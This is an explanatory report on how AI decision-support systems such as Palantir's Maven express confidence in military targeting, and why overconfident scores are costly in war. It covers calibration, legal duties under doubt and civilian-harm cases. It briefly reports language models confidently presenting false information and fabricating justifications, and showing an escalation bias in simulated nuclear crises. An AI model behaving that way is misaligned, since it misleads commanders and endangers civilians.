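# Communicating the confidence and context of AI outputs in military decision support

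## Military decision support systems and what their outputs mean

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a military decision that a person then makes. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone video, keep a shared map of friendly and enemy units, propose targets, summarise intelligence and draft plans. The operator is whoever reads the output and acts on it or passes it on, from an analyst to a commander. Much of the output is an estimate, so the operator also needs to know how likely it is to be right and what it is based on.

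The research literature has no agreed definition of military decision support systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes them by six functions. The software takes in and organises many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares its stored knowledge with other authorised users, and exchanges data directly with existing military systems. An air defender might receive a list of airborne objects that could pose a threat and the units able to intercept them. A logistics planner might receive a list of the units closest to running out of ammunition. Examples outside the United States include Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

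Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets with no further decision by a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s, which can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators activate that mode. With decision support, a person has to approve the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Palantir, which supplies the main American system, maintains that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The distinction is real but smaller than it sounds, because software may have found, labelled and ranked the object and matched a weapon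 to it before a person approves the strike, and that person may have little besides the software's output to go on.

### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things, so the Pentagon wanted software to direct their attention (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The present system does much more than that, and one can follow a single target through it.

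Data arrive from satellites, drones, radars, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and written reports. Computer vision models trained on millions of labelled images search the imagery for military objects. Yellow boxes on the operator's screen mark potential targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The software also combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate, a process called fusion. For example, Maven merges navigation data on the military's own forces from several sources on one map, according to Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024).

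With a few clicks, an operator turns a mark on the map into a detection and moves it into a workflow. The detection can then become a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider an object or person for attack and comes before legal review and approval. The software next suggests courses of action, including which aircraft or artillery unit might strike and with what munition. Once a person approves, Maven can send the target data and the fire order directly to the command system that Army artillery units already use, without anyone retyping them. Stanley told his audience that the sequence he had just demonstrated used to take hours.

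### Inference, confidence and context

An inference is a conclusion a model draws from data. If a camera records a pattern of light and the model labels it "missile launcher", the label is the model's estimate of what produced the light. A confidence score is a number the system attaches to an inference to express how likely the inference is to be right, usually as a percentage or a value between 0 and 1.

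Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Suppose a system gives 200 detections a score of 90%. If later checks confirm 180 of them, the scores are calibrated at that level. If the checks confirm only 140, or 70%, the system is overconfident. A calibrated system satisfies P(correct | score = p) = p for every value of p. Calibration is a property of many outputs, so an operator cannot judge it from a single detection.

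To interpret an output, a reader needs to know its context, which consists of its sources, the age of the data, the conditions in which the system was tested, and the assumptions behind the result. The tested conditions are the terrain, sensors, weather, target types and enemy behaviour for which someone has measured the system's accuracy. A detector's excellent record over open desert does not establish how accurate it is over snow-covered forest. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data on which it was trained and tested. In its guidance for commanders, CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. One safeguard is abstention, in which the system gives no answer when its confidence is too low or the conditions fall outside those tested.

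### Four kinds of output

The meaning of "confidence" depends on the kind of output it accompanies. The simplest kind is a classification, which assigns an object to a category. For example, a vision model might label a shape in a satellite image "missile launcher, 92%". If the system is calibrated, 92 of every 100 objects with that label and score are launchers. However, many classifiers divide their confidence among a fixed list of categories. If the list doesn't include cranes or inflatable decoys, the classifier assigns them to whichever category they most resemble, sometimes with a high score. The score also applies only to the category, not to whether the launcher works, whose it is or whether anyone may lawfully attack it.

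A fused track is a running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity, which software assembles from several reports. For example, a radar return, a drone video and an intercepted radio call might together produce one symbol moving along a road, labelled "launcher". Confidence could refer to position, such as a 95% probability that the object lies within 50 metres of the symbol, to association, the judgement that all the reports concern the same object, or to identity, the judgement that the object is a launcher. Confidence can be high for one of these and low for another. The radar may fix the position closely while the radio call came from a different truck two kilometres back, so the operator sees a precisely placed symbol with the wrong label.

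A ranked list puts objects or options in order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe one for an artillery officer at a corps headquarters that sets out likely threats, the priority for engaging them and the units best able to do it. The equivalent in air operations is the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List, which staffs have lately compiled mostly in spreadsheets and slides. Users can easily mistake a high place on such a list for a sure identification. Suppose software multiplies the probability that an object's label is correct by the object's military value on a ten-point scale. A doubtful launcher (probability 0.4, value 10) scores 4.0 and outranks a near-certain supply truck (probability 0.9, value 4), which scores 3.6. Confidence in the ranking itself could mean the chance that the order would stay the same after a small change in the data or the weights. Such confidence is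 hard to check afterwards, since no observation can settle whether a target was really the third most important when importance depends on what the commander wants to achieve.

Confidence is hardest to judge when the output is text. A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. A staff officer might use one to condense a night's intelligence reports into a paragraph or to draft a course of action. The probabilities the model computes are for words rather than the truth of claims, so a fluent false sentence can have a high probability. The model generates phrases such as "with high confidence" in the same way as the rest of the text. A paragraph can also contain a dozen claims of differing quality, so a single score for the whole would be of little use to the reader. CSET cautions that language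 models can mislead users by presenting incorrect information confidently and by fabricating justifications.

A plan's chance of success is harder to estimate, whether a person or a system drafts the plan, because it depends on what the enemy will do. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models do not exist. No system can remove all uncertainty about the enemy's actions. The launcher's 92% is meaningful because someone counted the outcomes in a large set of similar cases, and a 70% chance that a plan will succeed has no such basis.

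### Trusting an output too much or too little

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. For example, an analyst who has seen the detector mistake a bus for a launcher might dismiss a later detection that is correct. In both cases the person gives the advice the wrong weight, so a trustworthy indication of confidence should, in principle, reduce both errors.

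Outside observers can find it hard to tell automation bias from justified reliance. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author, describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and was won over. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little insight into why the software had flagged them. Accepting them all was the right response if every target was sound, but it is worrying that he had so little means of knowing whether they were.

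### Scale of use

Maven has spread quickly. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the system in August 2020, without especially good results, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people there did work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though this comparison does not cover accuracy. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 for January 2026 and more than 100,000 for September.

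By March 2026 every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, was using Maven (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026), and in November the Coast Guard included it in its plans (Harper, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026). Many of these users have no role in targeting. Marines, for example, now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application.

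On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, a formal programme with stable funding, by the end of September. Whether officials met the deadline is unclear. In late November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still referred to a directive to make the change, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed the programme. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the office responsible is now called the Super Intelligence Office, though the new name does not reflect any technical change.

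Public figures on targeting are loosely defined. Manson reported in May 2026 that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, and that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. Tom's Hardware attributes a much higher rate to Whitworth, 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The two may count different things, since "processing" a target could mean anything from flagging an object to preparing a complete strike option. Both describe the system's capacity, and staffs may use far less of it.

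The number of strikes is better documented. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the US military hit 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of about 340 a day. The pace was faster at the start. According to the Defense Department, whose figure Terrill repeats, the military hit more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) also puts the total above 13,000 and reports that the military used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages. None of these accounts gives the share of targets that software found first or the share it got wrong. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

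Language models also reach military staff outside Maven. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, its central portal for generative AI tools, in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. ExecutiveGov reported that by September 2026 the portal offered models from OpenAI and xAI alongside Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon was moving its policy search tool there. An officer can therefore put machine-written text into a briefing without using a targeting system.

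## Why overconfident outputs cost more in warfighting than in commercial use

Several models now available to military staff, including Google's Gemini, began as commercial products. Most commercial users can tolerate somewhat overconfident outputs. Whether a commander can tolerate them depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how soon anyone would notice it.

### When a wrong score changes the decision

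Suppose an operator can either act on an output or leave it alone. Let W be the cost of acting when the output is wrong, and M the cost of not acting when it is right. Correct choices cost nothing. If the output is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)W on average and holding back costs pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to

p > W/(W + M).

Suppose a system reports 98% confidence in its outputs but is right 90% of the time. If a shop uses it to recommend products, a wasted place on the page (W) costs about as much as a missed sale (M), so the threshold for showing a product is 50%. Both 98% and 90% are far above that, so the overconfidence doesn't change the shop's decision to show the product.

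If striking the wrong target does 50 times as much harm as failing to strike a valid one, the threshold for a strike rises to 50/51, or 98.04%. The displayed score of 98% is just below that, so striking and holding fire look almost equally harmful. If the score were accurate, 100 strikes would do 2 × 50 = 100 units of harm, and holding fire would do 98. At the true rate of 90%, ten of the 100 strikes hit the wrong target and do 10 × 50 = 500 units of harm, against 90 for holding fire. An operator who treats 98% as close enough to the threshold therefore picks the option that does more than five times as much harm.

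The error reverses a decision only when the threshold lies between the true accuracy (90%) and the displayed one (98%). For this system, that means W is between 9 and 49 times M. If W = 40M, the threshold is 97.6% and the displayed 98% exceeds it, so an operator who follows the rule exactly will strike, with a loss of 400 units instead of 90. If W is less than 9 times M, the operator should strike at either accuracy, and if W is more than 49 times M, the operator should hold fire at either.

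In missile defence, underconfidence can be the greater danger, because firing at a false track mostly wastes an interceptor, while letting a real missile through may mean losing a ship or a barracks. With M = 50W, the threshold for firing drops to 1/51, about 2%. Suppose the system assigns a 1% probability to tracks that turn out to be missiles 10% of the time. The crew ignores them, and 100 such tracks lead to a loss of 10 × 50 = 500 units, compared with 90 if the crew had fired at all of them. This holds only when false tracks are birds or clutter. W is no longer small where a false track could be an airliner, as in 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

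These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them and there is no agreed unit for comparing a dead family with an escaped launcher. The harm from an error can also change within minutes. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, imagines a target that is about to move when the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius than the one first planned. The system's confidence in the label is unchanged, but a wrong strike would now hurt more people, so the confidence needed to justify the strike is higher. A single cut-off score fixed before the operation would not suit both strikes.

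### Other differences from commercial use

A firm can refund a customer and correct its rankings, but an army cannot reverse a strike and may not compensate the victims. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, accepts that three American air strikes in Yemen that April killed 153 civilians. For each strike, it records a decision not to make voluntary payments. Its accounts of the three strikes do not mention AI. Companies commonly test an unproven model on a small share of their customers, such as 1%, but an army cannot decently test one on strikes because the harm is irreversible.

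Enemies also try to make the model wrong. Camouflage mainly causes missed detections. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Decoys are worse for an operator who relies on the confidence score, because they can receive a high one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify spoofed sensor data and corrupted training data as further threats. Banks and email providers also face deliberate deception, but most shoppers don't try to deceive the systems they use. In war, the enemy chooses where and how to be seen, and will prefer conditions in which the detector performs badly. Accuracy measured on undisguised vehicles therefore probably overstates accuracy in combat.

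Data from real combat are scarce. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that hardly any tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. Commercial models also fail in new conditions. The same paper notes that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to go wrong in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. But a retailer can retrain its models on new sales figures every day, while a force entering a new war has little data from that war until it has begun to fight.

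Exercises can reveal some of an AI system's weaknesses before it is used in operations. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, practised with Maven's algorithms for about a year before using them in operations after 7 October 2023, according to its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, in Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. In exercises late that year, an AI recommendation engine often did worse than people at proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. However, exercises can miss problems that would arise in combat, because they include only the surprises their designers thought of.

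Time pressure takes away a third option, checking first, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose W = 10M and a second look would settle the matter for certain. If the 98% were accurate, striking would carry an average loss of 0.2M, so the second look would be worth at most 0.2M. At the true 90%, the better immediate choice is to hold fire, with an average loss of 0.9M, so the second look is worth up to 0.9M. The inflated score makes checking seem hardly worthwhile when the operator has the least time for it. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, human judgement risks becoming a formality.

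Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people as potential targets, and an Israeli intelligence source said he would spend 20 seconds on each. Moore gave a more reassuring account of American practice, telling Bloomberg News that a person checks every step that involves AI and that it "tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That may well be true when a school bus is labelled as a tank, but it is less plausible when a civilian lorry is labelled as a military one, which is the sort of mistake a good detector would still make.

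Many decisions may also depend on a single model. Suppose 100 strikes are based on labels that are right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, about ten strikes will be wrong, and the chance of 20 or more is roughly one in 500. But suppose all the labels come from one model, and there is a 10% chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools it every time. If the model makes no other errors, either all 100 strikes are wrong or none is. The average is still ten, but the chance of 20 or more is now one in ten. Human analysts share blind spots too, but a large staff gives more people a chance to disagree, and Maven's attraction is that it needs a much smaller staff.

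Even when errors are independent, their number grows with the number of decisions. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day. If one in ten were mistaken in both cases, the errors would rise from ten a year to five a day. A shop's recommendation model repeats its mistakes over far more decisions, but each mistake is trivial.

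A wrong strike can escalate a conflict by drawing retaliation or bringing another state into a war. The harm then extends beyond the people near the impact and has no obvious upper limit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report research in which language models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises when time was short. Simulations are weak evidence of what commanders would do with such advice, but they suggest that a model's confident recommendation to strike deserves separate scrutiny from its confident identification of a vehicle.

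### Late feedback and missing feedback

Calibration requires comparing confidence scores with outcomes. An online shop learns within seconds whether a customer clicked, but establishing the outcome of a strike may take years, and a military that holds fire may never learn whether the object was a real target. Lenders have a similar problem, because they do not find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

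The Department of War's report for 2025 illustrates the delay in counting civilian deaths. It adds eight from an operation at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018, and a teenager killed near El Burr, Somalia, that April, whom investigators identified after re-examining footage of the strike. Fifteen incidents in Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026. The findings are estimates, since the military accepts a death when it judges American responsibility "more likely than not". They can also contain mistakes. For a strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. Still, the United States is one of very few countries that publish such figures, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action.

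Software's part in a strike sometimes becomes public only long afterwards. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that two farm labourers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project, and the number of strikes it assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

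### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to an attack that had killed three US service members in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, according to his brother's account in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent.

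The first official acknowledgement came almost eleven months later, on 31 December, in the *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) of CJTF-OIR, the American-led task force against Islamic State. The task force had taken up the case because of a report from Airwars. It counted two civilian deaths across al-Qaim and a second site in Syria, without saying who died where. A condolence letter to the family followed on 29 January 2025. Later that year, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) counted one man killed at al-Qaim. It says that airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike in good weather, and that the unit involved interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site. The clear view of the explosion evidently did not establish who was standing beside the car.

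Some facts about al-Rawi remain disputed. Airwars found that most sources described him as a civilian, but one listed him among a militia brigade's dead. Residents told Reuters that armed groups kept large stores of weapons in the neighbourhood. The American government accepts that he was a civilian.

The military has acknowledged much less about AI's role than accounts of the case often suggest. Within weeks of the strikes, Moore said that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets for that night's raids, and that Maven helped people find possible targets but did not verify them. She did not mention the car in al-Qaim. When the investigators asked about al-Rawi, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.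 Marijan goes further than this record when she calls al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of a strike in which the military officially acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

The two replies are hard to reconcile, unless the internal inquiry found no sign of AI because nobody had looked for it. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says that none examined the technology behind the choice of target. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, goes further in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), concluding that the command is not keeping records that would let it trace how a target was selected. It is also possible that such records exist but nobody has connected them to the casualty file.

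Neither the military nor the investigators have shown that a model flagged the car, that anyone saw a confidence score for it, or that the score was too high. The target may have been valid, and al-Rawi may have been killed because he was close to it. CENTCOM told The Independent that it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI misidentified someone. It does illustrate a problem with feedback, because a command that cannot say whether software contributed to a strike cannot use the result to correct the software's scores.

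### Doubt in the law of armed conflict

Commercial users can set their own tolerance for error, within limits, but commanders have legal duties that apply when they are unsure. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Dorsey and Luke Moffett of Queen's University Belfast list the main ones: parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians, make efforts to verify that a target is military, and assume civilian status when in doubt.

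The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified it, the government declared that it understood the rule on persons to apply only where substantial doubt remained after the available information had been assessed. It also declared that it did not understand the rule to override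 a commander's duty to protect his troops.

The United States signed the protocol but has never ratified it, and the Pentagon has changed its position on cases where civilian status is in doubt. The 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual said that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 edition instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Department of War still cites that edition in its report for 2025.

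The American wording leaves room for disagreement about how much information is enough. A detection marked 90% arguably "indicates" a military objective, but it also arguably leaves doubt. An inflated score can remove a doubt that should have prompted another check. Lawyers generally judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so one who relied in good faith on a bad score might have broken no rule, even though the presumption had protected nobody. Dorsey and Moffett stress the opposite risk, that commanders remain responsible even when they rely on AI.

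The law also departs from the cost rule. In the formula, a valuable target raises M and so lowers the probability needed to attack. Articles 50 and 52 make no such adjustment for value, and the importance of a suspected headquarters is not evidence that it is a headquarters. Military value should be considered later, in the proportionality test, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Dorsey and Moffett complain that states are skipping the slower work of precaution and going straight to proportionality. A single score that mixed identity with importance, like the ranked list in the previous section, would make it easier to skip precaution.

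### Where the contrast fails

Some civilian uses have stakes as high as those of a military strike. A surgeon who trusts a false positive may remove a healthy organ, and a doctor who trusts a false negative may miss a cancer. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision support has a long history in medicine. In aviation, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on false readings from a single sensor and contributed to two crashes within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software was not AI, but the harm was irreversible, the crews had little time, and one design flaw affected a whole fleet.

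This section mainly contrasts warfighting with recommendations, advertising and search, which make up much of commercial AI. The contrast applies much less to civilian fields that regulators treat as safety-critical, such as medicine and aviation, which differ from war more in feedback and deception than in stakes. A laboratory can often test a tissue sample within days, and no adversary is trying to deceive the scanner. In aviation, investigators recover flight recorders after crashes, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash.

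Much military use of AI resembles ordinary business use. Probasco and colleagues list predictive maintenance, supply planning and media summaries among the available applications, and Wood and colleagues add the armed forces' own bureaucracy. If a model wrongly predicts that a lorry needs a new gearbox, a mechanic wastes an afternoon, whether in the army or at a haulage firm. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. The cost rule supports them, since the threshold depends on the decision, not on the organisation making it. But business-like applications can also affect combat, as when a forecasting error that would be harmless at a home depot leaves a unit at the front without ammunition.

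People can also be wrongly certain. Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attribute the 2026 strike on a school in Minab to outdated information that people had gathered and kept.

Holding fire can also kill people, because a launcher left alone may fire on a town and hit soldiers or civilians. Shereshevsky notes that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, so a commander who holds fire will rarely face legal blame, but waiting can still do military and human harm. If the system in the earlier example with W = 50M displays 90% for targets that are right 99% of the time, the operator holds fire and loses 99 units per 100 cases, when striking would have lost 50. That extra loss of 49 units is far smaller than the 410 lost to overconfidence in the same example. People may also add their own caution.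 In an experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers.

A developer cannot make a system safe by lowering every confidence score, because the harm from a missed target depends on who is using the system. The same detector might serve a strike cell, for which missing a target is usually less harmful than a false identification, and an air defence crew, whom a missed target could kill. Both need scores that match how often the detector is right, so that each can apply its own threshold.

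## How a model's confidence score is produced, tested and corrected

An image classifier first produces a raw number, called a logit, for each category on its list. The category with the highest logit becomes the label. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative, so developers usually convert them into scores with the softmax function. If the logits for K categories are z₁ to z_K, the score for category i is

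pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)].

The exponentials make every number positive, and dividing each one by their total makes the scores add up to 1. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives an image logits of 4.0 for missile launcher, 1.2 for lorry and 0.3 for bus. The exponentials are 54.6, 3.3 and 1.4, with a total of 59.3, so the scores are 92%, 6% and 2%, and the operator sees "missile launcher, 92%".

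This calculation does not check how often such labels turn out to be right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that softmax scores obey the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated, and gives the example of a vehicle classifier whose scores were too close to 0 and 1. Softmax also ignores how well the image fits the list as a whole. Only the differences between logits matter, so lowering each of the logits above by five, to −1.0, −3.8 and −4.7, gives the same 92%. An object that resembles nothing in the training data can therefore get a high score.

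Training tends to push a network's confidence scores up. It reduces a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct category. A correct label with a score of 90% has a loss of 0.105, and one with 99% has a loss of 0.010. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the scores towards 100%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed the effect on a benchmark of small photographs. Late in training, the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images got worse, which shows that the network's probabilities had become less accurate.

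Newer networks do not all have this fault. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), written at the British defence company QinetiQ, cites later work in which a network's design affected calibration more than its size did, and some recent designs were among the best calibrated. Developers therefore have to measure calibration for each model.

### Measuring calibration

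To test a model's confidence scores, a tester needs labelled examples that the model did not train on. The tester sorts the model's outputs into bins by score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it.

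Suppose a detector marks 1,000 objects "launcher, 90%" and later checks confirm 780 of them. The point on the diagram is 12 percentage points below the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of such gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. With only one bin in use, the ECE is 0.12. If the detector also marked 1,000 objects 60% and was right about 600 of them, its ECE would halve to 0.06, although its 90% marks would be as misleading as before. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also reporting the largest gap in any bin, which would still be 0.12.

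The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. In the example, each correct detection contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The total for the 1,000 detections is 7.8 + 178.2 = 186, so the Brier score is 0.186. If the detector had displayed 78% instead, the Brier score would have been 0.172. This error would remain because the detector gives the same confidence score to correct and wrong detections.

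ECE does not measure that second weakness. A detector that scores all 1,000 objects at 78% has an ECE of zero, but its scores do not help the operator tell which 220 are not launchers. Another detector might score 800 of the objects at 95%, of which 760 are launchers, and the other 200 at 10%, of which 20 are launchers. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.056, and its scores are far more useful to the operator.

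Calibration errors in different conditions can also cancel out. Suppose a model marks 1,000 detections as 90% confident. Of these, 500 are over desert, where 490 are right, and 500 are over forest, where 410 are right. The scores look perfectly calibrated overall because 900 of the 1,000 detections are right, but the actual rate is 98% over desert and 82% over forest. Lane describes a version of the reliability diagram that splits each bin into groups to reveal such differences.

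Object detectors pose a further problem because they score only the objects they find. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains that testers therefore put individual detections into bins. Launchers that the detector misses are left out of the bins, so a detector can miss half of them and still be perfectly calibrated.

A blank area on the map is also not a calibrated estimate that the area is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes attempts to correct two detectors' scores for test boxes of one fixed size. The best correction reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, but on boxes of other sizes the error was about as high as it had been without correction.

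### Temperature scaling and distribution shift

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled data kept out of training. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme.

For a two-category output, the difference between the logits is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. A score of 90% corresponds to ln 9 = 2.197, and the observed accuracy of 78% corresponds to ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.266. Dividing the first by the second gives a temperature T of about 1.74. The same temperature changes a score of 99% to 93% and 60% to 56%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The highest-scoring category stays the highest, so temperature scaling never changes a label and cannot make a detector more accurate.

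Guo and colleagues found that this one number often worked better than more elaborate corrections. For one network on the 100-category benchmark, it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But they assumed that the data used to choose T came from the same distribution as the test data. If the detector moves to a new theatre where only half of its raw 90% marks are right, temperature scaling still turns 90% into 78%, because T was chosen without data from that theatre.

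Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this failure on satellite and aerial images. They trained a small final layer on each of 16 pretrained networks to classify images, and chose T on 400 clean images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For networks pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, the calibration error was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it, compared with about 0.03 on clean images before correction. Nearly all the errors were toward overconfidence.

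The cloud was artificial and the labels were civilian, such as types of land use, so these figures do not measure any military system. But the failure does not depend on the subject of the images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) had already reported it with photographs. Developers of geospatial models also rarely check for it. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that introduced such models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

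Abstention has the same weakness if it depends on the model's own score. On clean images, discarding the least confident tenth of the answers raised the accuracy of the rest. As the simulated damage increased, this gain shrank to zero because low confidence no longer identified the mistakes. For a few networks, discarding those answers made the rest slightly less accurate. A system that should abstain in unfamiliar conditions therefore needs a separate way to detect them, which the next section covers.

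A model's accuracy on radar images can fall sharply when the surroundings change. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested a network trained to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which show the ground through cloud and darkness. The network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in scenes like those it had trained on, but only 22.8% in new scenes. In a related test that mixed the scenes, a network identified 63.3% of vehicles even with the vehicle itself blanked out, because it had learned to recognise the background.

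Shaya's experiment suggests why a temperature, T, fitted in one place can be useless in another, although it did not measure confidence. The developer would have chosen T for a network that was almost always right, but was right partly for the wrong reasons.

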